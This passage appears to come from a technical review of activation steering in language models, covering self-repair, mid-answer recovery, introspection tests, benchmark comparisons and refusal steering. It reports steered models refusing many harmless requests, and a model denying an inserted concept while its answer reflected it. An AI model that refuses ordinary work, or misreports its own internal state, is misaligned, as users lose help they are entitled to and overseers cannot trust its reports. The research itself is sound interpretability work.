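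Combining the three directions makes the edit almost twice as long as using one, so the researchers also suppressed the philosophy feature alone at −1000, which disturbs the residual stream about as much. Only 1 of 90 answers then contained the codes, though with numbers this small the true rates could be closer than the observed ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing one feature at matching size ruined 3 of 24 answers to everyday requests and editing three ruined 5 of 24, so most of the joint effect there may come from the larger size of the edit.

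The choice of direction had a clearer effect. In Gemma, strengthening three features together made 58.3% of the answers to everyday requests degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, none of 120 answers degenerated when the researchers pushed against random directions with edits as large as those along features. The length of an added vector is therefore a poor measure of the harm it will do, so a strength that is safe for one direction may be far too high for another.

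## Later layers that counteract an edit

Later layers can also undo part of an edit. Researchers first noticed this when they removed parts of a model to find out what those parts did. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes later in the model must have restored the other 0.3. They call this self-repair, though the model doesn't need to detect that anything is missing.

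*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had measured it a year earlier in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers took 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. The effect was strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where later changes restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit. This happened even though the model's training didn't randomly switch parts off, which is how some networks learn to cope with missing parts.

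Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the logit. An average such as 70% therefore poorly predicts the result for any one prompt.

### How a lost effect comes back

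Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head that writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream's vector, so the last normalisation step scales up everything that remains. If the head's own contribution changes by ΔD and the step's divisor goes from S to S′, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

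even if no later head or MLP responds. With a logit of 10, a ΔD of −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up for almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's contribution on average, but treat this as a rough indication.

When a component is removed, later components that had been counteracting it also stop doing so. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1, and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer lowers the logit, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Similarly, when the model is about to repeat a word from the prompt, some attention heads attend to the earlier copy and lower that word's logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in one setting to this mechanism.

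Finally, backup components can take over when the main ones are removed. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three main heads in GPT-2 small retrieve the name "Mary". Earlier work had identified eight other heads that do this when the main ones are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that these backups are easy to overlook. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above another head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by how much their effect grew once the three main heads were gone raised this to 94%. Ablating features one at a time could miss backups in the same way.

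*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured all three mechanisms together on sentences of this kind. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the net change in other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and most of the rest from normalisation.

### Repair as a fixed response

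Because self-repair was so noisy, Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is a fixed response that was there before the edit. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They shifted these neurons in steps toward the values they had for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the right verdict:

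E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, while "own" and γ are constants for each component and type of statement. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 lowers the right verdict by 0.5 in the unedited model and raises it by 0.5 at λ = 0. Its effect is the same linear function of λ in both states, but someone who compared only those two might think that a backup had switched on.

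Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of these 68 worked against the edited neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The proportions may not hold for components in general, because the study chose components whose output directions matched words for truth or falsity.

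If repair is this close to linear, the first-order forecast already accounts for it, because the slope at the unedited state includes the response of every later component. The better a component's input weights line up with what the edited neuron writes, the steeper its line tends to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the weights can be used to roughly predict which components will respond strongly. They don't show whether a component will oppose the edit or reinforce it. The response levelled off past λ = −1, so the straight line may not predict the response to strong steering.

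Most of these experiments removed or reversed something, whereas steering usually adds. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) follows an addition through diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise over many passes. The experimenters edited the model's internal estimate of its progress through these passes. After an edit in layer 6, a probe's reading drifted back almost to its unedited value by the final blocks. Only extreme values left a lasting difference. An edit that is clear one layer later may therefore almost disappear by the output, as in the flat regions described above. Editing many layers at once might prevent this by renewing the change.

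### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from an edit as it writes an answer, because the text it has already written is part of its input. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

They gave the models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer with an SAE feature for an unrelated topic. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's ordinary answers, along with any features whose labels were abstract, and drew at random from the rest. They applied the edit to every generated token. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. For each feature,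 they searched for the steering strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average.

In one answer about probability, steering with a feature for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B write about standing, sitting and lying. The model then stopped, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

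Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of trials. The other four models recovered in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Recovery was most common slightly below the chosen steering strength, and the text became repetitive at higher strengths. The count excludes answers that gradually returned to the question without an explicit restart.

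The difference between models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues edited Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48% to 62%, so the largest model had more layers after the edit to counteract it. They chose that layer partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. Llama-3.3-70B also differs from the Gemma models in architecture and training.

A search for features linked to self-correction compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 in Llama-3.3-70B. Setting all of them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing 26 random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new questions, removing the features cut the rate by 30% to 45% from a starting rate of 5.0%. These features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it doesn't depend on them. About half of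 them were more active when the answer was on topic, and removing either half had a similar effect, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text.

Off-topic text written under steering is enough to make a model start its answer again, even when the model reading it is not steered. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering. It started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model started again in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Steering therefore seems to make both restarts and successful corrections rarer.

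Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. After the model wrote a correction, the rest of its steered answer scored 54.5 on a separate relevance scale. The score was 30.4 when the experimenters instead gave it an on-topic passage of the same length and let it continue under steering, and 8.7 without a passage. The correction seems to do more than supply on-topic text, but the comparison probably favours the correction, because an answer counted as a recovery only if its later attempt had already scored better than its first.

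The prompt can affect recovery more than the 26 features do. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. A steering test without that instruction would underestimate how often the edit fails when the instruction is present. Measuring only the first few dozen tokens would miss most recoveries.

### Reporting an inserted concept

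*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic experiments, first published in October 2025, that tested whether a model can report an edit before it has affected the text. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might insert a thought into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. The inserted vector was the model's activation on a request to talk about one word, minus its average activation for other words. An answer counted only if the model reported an insertion before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

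Claude Opus 4.1 detected the inserted concept about 20% of the time when the edit used the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. Weak edits often went unreported, and strong ones could dominate the answer. An edit can also change the text while the model denies that there is one. In one case, the inserted concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

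The edit may simply make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such shift on unrelated yes-or-no questions, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that later work found a shift toward "yes" does confound the test. It also reports that models detect an edit far more reliably than they identify its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models were highly sensitive to the prompt's wording but still detected edits more often than the paper's controls could explain.

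*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduced the basic result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but these models often reported an inserted thought when the experimenters had manipulated the prompt instead. They may be responding to anything unusual rather than detecting a change to their activations.

Detection also depends on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials.

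Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anything had been inserted in its text, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the insertion. That signal weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to insertions from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Even a correct forecast of middle-layer features could therefore fail to predict the model's answer.

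Another of Lindsey's experiments may help explain why steering made restarts rarer. When Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Steering toward a topic might likewise make a model less likely to treat its own off-topic text as a mistake.

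### Are larger models harder to steer?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report that difference-in-means vectors for refusal have less effect in larger models. They tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and summarised the largest effect y in each with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · exp(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so almost the whole decline lies between 7 and 13 billion. It also has three adjustable numbers for only three models, so a good fit says little about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector, but they didn't test this. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) likewise found Llama 3 70B more robust to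 steering than the 8B version.

Such comparisons depend on how the experimenters set the steering strength, α. *How Far Can You Steer?* points out that the same α isn't comparable across models, because the typical length of residual stream vectors differs between them. Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to the average length of the activation differences, which doesn't correct for this difference between models.

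Other results suggest that larger models can be easier to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the average change in the target word's probability was about 3.4 times as large in Pythia 6.9B as in Pythia 160M, though it levelled off from 2.8B. *Look Before You Steer* reports mixed results for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2. At the strengths tested, 12 of 100 features in the 2B model never raised refusals enough, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B model. But the features that did work needed a higher average strength in the 9B model (4.25) than in the 2B model (3.39).

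Self-repair within a forward pass even became weaker with size in the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested. They removed name-retrieving heads with a similar total contribution from each model and measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. They then repeated the test while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs. All values are in logits, and a negative fall means that the lead grew:

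| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss, while the three larger ones recovered less than half. One reason is that the smaller models had more suppression to remove. The suppressing heads normally lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Blocking the repair increased the loss in every model, so the larger ones also compensate to some extent. The trend also held in OPT, a second model family, but only for this one task.

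In a larger model, later layers might therefore counteract an added vector more and compensate for a removed component less. Results from a small model predict both effects poorly, so someone who moves an edit to a larger model will need to measure its effect and set its strength again.

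## Feature steering compared with prompting and other methods

A feature edit whose effect persists through the later layers may still work less well than other ways of changing what a model writes. To get a text about baseball, for example, a user can prompt the model for one or train it on a few dozen examples. Comparing these methods requires a single score that covers the different ways a text can fail.

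### Grading a steered text

As described above, AxBench takes a judge model's grades from 0 to 2 for concept (c), instruction-following (i) and fluency (f), and combines them as a harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any grade is zero. These invented grades show what the formula does as an edit gets stronger:

| Edit | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
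|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Very strong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under an ordinary average, a model that ignores the concept scores as well as one that is steered very strongly toward it. The harmonic mean is zero for both, because the first ignores the concept and the second, despite a perfect concept grade, no longer answers the request.

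Jørgensen and Hansen publish several graded responses from Gemma 2 9B. When they steered with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. The response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly, and that response scored 1.5.

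The judge also makes mistakes, and a single wrong zero reduces the whole score to zero. For example, it gave 0 for ornithology to a steered biography in which Walt Disney started life as a mousey-looking bird among finches and sparrows, and 0 for Spain to a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher grades than GPT-4o-mini did, though Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the model's grading was biased.

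Because so many responses score zero, a method's average score mostly reflects how often it works at all. For example, an average of 0.165 could mean that one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

### The AxBench results

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of the four layers, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatically written labels for SAE features. Methods that needed training data got 144 example responses per concept, half of them with the concept and half without. The steered model then answered ordinary requests in up to 128 tokens. The main methods were:

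- Prompting: another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the request.
- LoRA: training adds small matrices to the model's weights.
- LoReFT: training produces an edit to the model's activations and leaves the weights alone.
- ReFT-r1: training finds a single direction that both detects the concept and makes the model write about it. Wu and colleagues introduced this method with the benchmark.
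- Difference-in-means: the vector comes from the example responses.
- SAE: the vector is the decoder direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept.
- SAE-A: the vector is the decoder direction of whichever feature best separates the example responses.

These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
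| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so its scores differ between layers only because each layer was tested on its own set of concepts. In the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting. In the 9B model, prompting scored far higher than every other method, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions.

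Difference-in-means vectors had an average score 45% higher than SAE features. Their advantage was smaller when compared concept by concept. With ties counted as half a win, they beat the SAE feature on 58.7% of concepts, while prompting beat it on 94.5%. SAE features did better than several other simple methods, including steering along a linear probe's direction, which averaged 0.098. The claim in the paper's title that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs is true of prompting and difference-in-means but not of every baseline in the study.

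ReFT-r1 is the most useful comparison for understanding why SAE features did badly, because it also steers by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, yet it scored more than three times as high. Adding a vector can therefore work much better than it did with SAE features, provided the vector is the right one. To find that vector, ReFT-r1 needed labelled examples and gradient training for each concept, which SAEs are meant to make unnecessary.

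How well a feature detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Choosing features by the examples, as SAE-A does, raised this chance from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The distinction between input and output features, described above, would explain this.

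Two weaknesses in AxBench probably lower the SAE scores. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version, not the instruction-tuned one. More importantly, the benchmark counts a feature as a failure if it steers reliably toward something its label doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result, and note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

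### A reply with new labels and selected features

Jørgensen and Hansen's paper of May 2026 is a partial rebuttal. It keeps the AxBench scoring rule and changes most of what comes before it:

- Labels: the concepts are tags that people gave to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", in place of descriptions written by a language model.
- Features: for each forum, they keep only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, after removing features with a very low output score.
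- Strength: they choose each feature's clamping value from more responses than AxBench used, as described above.
- Layers and SAEs: they edit layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with only about ten active features per token.

To match features with tags, they treat each feature as a detector that fires when the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. The match score is

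2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tagged posts it detects, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it fires. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts it is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that are active almost exclusively on their topic.

With these changes, SAE features scored about as well on tags from several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, around 0.6 on this model. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. The gap between SAE features and prompting had mostly closed on the concept grade alone, so most of the remaining difference in overall score must have come from SAE steering following instructions less well or producing less fluent text.

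The new labels and the selection of features seem to matter more than the better search for steering strengths. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Selected features did better than random ones even when both kept their old labels. The output-score filter helped only a little, and SAEs with more active features per token steered about as well as those with fewer.

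The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. The LoRA and difference-in-means scores come from AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores come from tags chosen because a feature matched them well. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA and difference-in-means might have too. Showing that SAE features outperform difference-in-means vectors would require testing both on the same tags.

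Selection may also explain why SAE-A failed where this method succeeded, although both pick features by how well they detect a concept. SAE-A had to use a feature for each of the 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor. Arad and colleagues' output-score filter also removed concepts along with their features. An SAE can apparently steer well toward topics for which it has a good feature, but it may have none for the particular topic someone needs.

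The result also depends on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with its public SAEs. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and don't recommend it for production, though they think it is a good test of whether a feature's label is right.

They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow prompts. This unfairness matters if the aim is to judge how well SAEs capture what happens inside a model. For someone who only wants to control the text, the training is a reason to use prompts.

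### SAE features and difference-in-means vectors on maths and formatting

AxBench measures whether a model works a topic into its answer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared SAE and difference-in-means vectors on tasks with checkable answers. For the maths tests, Xie ran Gemma 2 on problems with and without eight worked examples before them. The difference-in-means vector was the average difference in activations between the two conditions. For the SAE, Xie listed the most active features at the prompt's last token in each condition and looked for ones that stood out only with the examples.

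Adding an SAE direction at constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since…". Xie therefore reduced the strength as the answer went on, using

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

for the token at step t, and rescaled the edited vector to its original length. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The edit thus pushes hard on the opening words and then leaves the model almost alone.

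The table shows the percentage of problems for which the right number appeared anywhere in the answer. The "guiding word" column shows results with one word added to the prompt by hand ("Since" for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model) and no steering.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Difference-in-means | SAE feature | Guiding word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
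| 2B, ASDIV | 49.2 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.4 | 58.2 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 69.7 |
| 9B, ASDIV | 73.1 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.8 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 95.3 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 80.6 |

The SAE feature beat the difference-in-means vector in seven of the eight comparisons, and a stricter count that accepts only the last number in the answer gives the same order. But the guiding word did almost exactly as well as the SAE feature. The difference-in-means vector worked similarly, making the 2B model begin with "If" and the 9B model with "First". One added word could also largely replace Sinii and colleagues' last-layer steering vector, which mostly made a model start with "To". Prompting with eight worked examples worked best on every test.

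On formatting, the results were more mixed. Xie steered the instruction-tuned 9B model toward a format without mentioning it in the prompt:

| Format | Difference-in-means | Best single SAE feature | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| All upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

Steering beat a plain instruction here, so prompting isn't always better. A constant edit suits a format like this because the format applies in the same way to nearly every word. For JSON, a structured data format, the difference-in-means vector succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE feature. When the task was to include particular words, Xie found no feature that distinguished prompts with the instruction from prompts without it.

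The feature labels were again a poor guide to the effects of steering. Neuronpedia labels the feature that produced upper-case text as being about rules in user agreements, and one of the features it labels as related to JSON never produced valid JSON.

### Single neurons as steering vectors

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, and it is useful for steering mainly because it supplies a long list of directions in advance. A model's MLPs already contain such a list, because each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector w, its column in the MLP's last matrix, to the MLP's output. Researchers can steer with w just as they would with an SAE's decoder direction.

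*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) reported that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readings of w through the Jacobian lens. The same neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

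Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which has given neurons a reputation for being hard to interpret. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that this matters less if one looks at what a neuron writes. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both, though its automated description doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

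The "John" neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of −w, and steering with +w would push the model away from "John". Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, a neuron's vector could be useful for edits in other layers.

Other results make the finding less surprising. Arora and Wu, who also led AxBench, and their colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons.

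A method that matches trained methods may still not match prompting, however. Trained vectors vary widely in quality. In AxBench, their average scores ranged from 0.026 for the worst to 0.543 for ReFT-r1. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that training a dictionary may add little control. Their method still requires someone to describe the neurons or compute the lens before choosing what to steer with.

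The number of candidates is large. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. Its makers pushed each one up and then down while asking "Who are you?". They added

± α r · w / ‖w‖

after the neuron's layer, where r is the typical length of the stream's vectors there. They began with α = 1.25 and tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in turn if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus."

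These edits are strong, at least as large relative to the stream as the best one in the Eiffel Tower experiment. About a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when the same prompts ran in different batches, which alters tiny rounding errors. The clear personas were more robust, with 536 of 580 appearing again in reruns. Attributing the personas to the neurons themselves would require knowing how often random directions of the same length produce one. The library also uses only one prompt, so a neuron that makes Qwen call itself a virus may affect a recipe request quite differently.

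### SAEs with frozen random parts

If neurons can stand in for learned features, perhaps random directions can too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay random, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
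- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on RAVEL, which tests how well facts can be edited with swaps like Hoang and colleagues' swap between Tokyo and Paris. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

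In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fully trained SAEs of one common design scored 0.72 to 0.74. The soft-frozen version matched this and reached 0.78 at one setting. The version with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.63 at the one setting reported. Language models could describe the soft-frozen SAEs' features almost as well as those of the fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

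An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 here, because it would leave all the other facts unchanged, whereas it would score zero in AxBench. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved at most about half of the trained SAE's gain, so training the directions did help.

The soft-frozen directions aren't really random either. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore still change the soft-frozen SAE's directions substantially, so its good score doesn't mean that arbitrary directions work as well as trained ones.

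RAVEL also makes it much easier for any dictionary to do well, because training selects which of the 73,728 features to copy for each kind of edit, and a large enough set of random directions can combine into almost any change. Steering with one feature can't combine directions this way. Single random directions behaved very differently from feature directions in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, so the frozen SAEs don't show that one could steer toward a topic by picking a direction at random.

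Korznikov and colleagues show that a good score for editing facts isn't evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. They made the same point with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the data's variance, but three of them had found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%. An SAE that finds mostly common features could have a good direction for frequent topics and nothing usable for rare ones, which would fit the uneven steering results from AxBench and Stack Exchange tags.

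### The same text score with different effects inside the model

Of these methods, prompting works best for getting a willing model to write about a topic, followed by directions trained for that purpose. SAE features work for some topics. These results don't show whether steering is useful when a prompt fails or for changing a behaviour that the model won't drop on request. The trials on refusal and bias come closer to testing this.

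The scores also depend on choosing a strength for each concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered toward four tasks, each at a different strength, and argues that people should rely on strong evaluations of behaviour rather than assume that directions stand for concepts. But that vector might score well on all four tasks in AxBench, because the benchmark would pick the best strength for each. A high score shows that a direction works at the chosen strength, which doesn't guarantee that half the strength gives half the effect or that the direction represents the concept.

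AxBench and the replies to it grade the finished text and don't record which downstream features changed. Two edits could both score 1.5 even if one changed 50 downstream features and the other changed 5,000. RAVEL checks for side effects, but only among a few facts about the same city. Duan counted changes in downstream features, but for much weaker edits, and didn't grade the resulting text. Anthropic used downstream connections to choose which feature to edit, then tested that choice by checking the model's answer.

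An experimenter could fairly easily measure both for the same edits by running AxBench as usual, applying an SAE at a later layer, and counting the features that change at the strength chosen for each concept. ReFT-r1 would be a natural first case. Its vectors score three times as high as SAE features, possibly because they change fewer unrelated features, or because they have a stronger effect on the few that matter for the text.

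## Trials on refusal, bias and other safety-relevant behaviour

Getting a model to mention baseball is an easy test, because mentioning it too often does little harm. An edit meant to make a model safer has to change one behaviour, even on requests nobody tried in advance, and leave the others unchanged. The value of a trial therefore depends on whether the experimenters could predict the edit's effect, whether the effect held on prompts they hadn't used to choose the edit, and what else changed.

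### Amplifying refusal in a small model

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests without further training. They gave it one plainly harmful request and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from this set at a high value and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised. The feature that raised refusals most consistently came from layer 6. They then held the feature at 10 or 12 on every prompt, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in.

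They compared the clamps with a safety instruction in the prompt. The refusal rates here are for Wild Guard, and the attacks are conversations that work up to a harmful request over several turns:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
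| Clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A single refusal was enough to find a feature that worked on other kinds of harm and against the multi-turn attacks, which had played no part in choosing it. The direction of the effect was therefore fairly well predicted, although with the feature set to 10, attacks on one of the five topics succeeded slightly more often than without steering.

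The side effects were large. At 12, the model refused 38 percentage points more of the harmful requests but 62 points more of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the low score came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model became much more likely to pick option C.

The instruction also made the model refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The instruction raised refusals of these from 21.6% to 55.2%, while the clamp at 10 raised them only to 36.4%.

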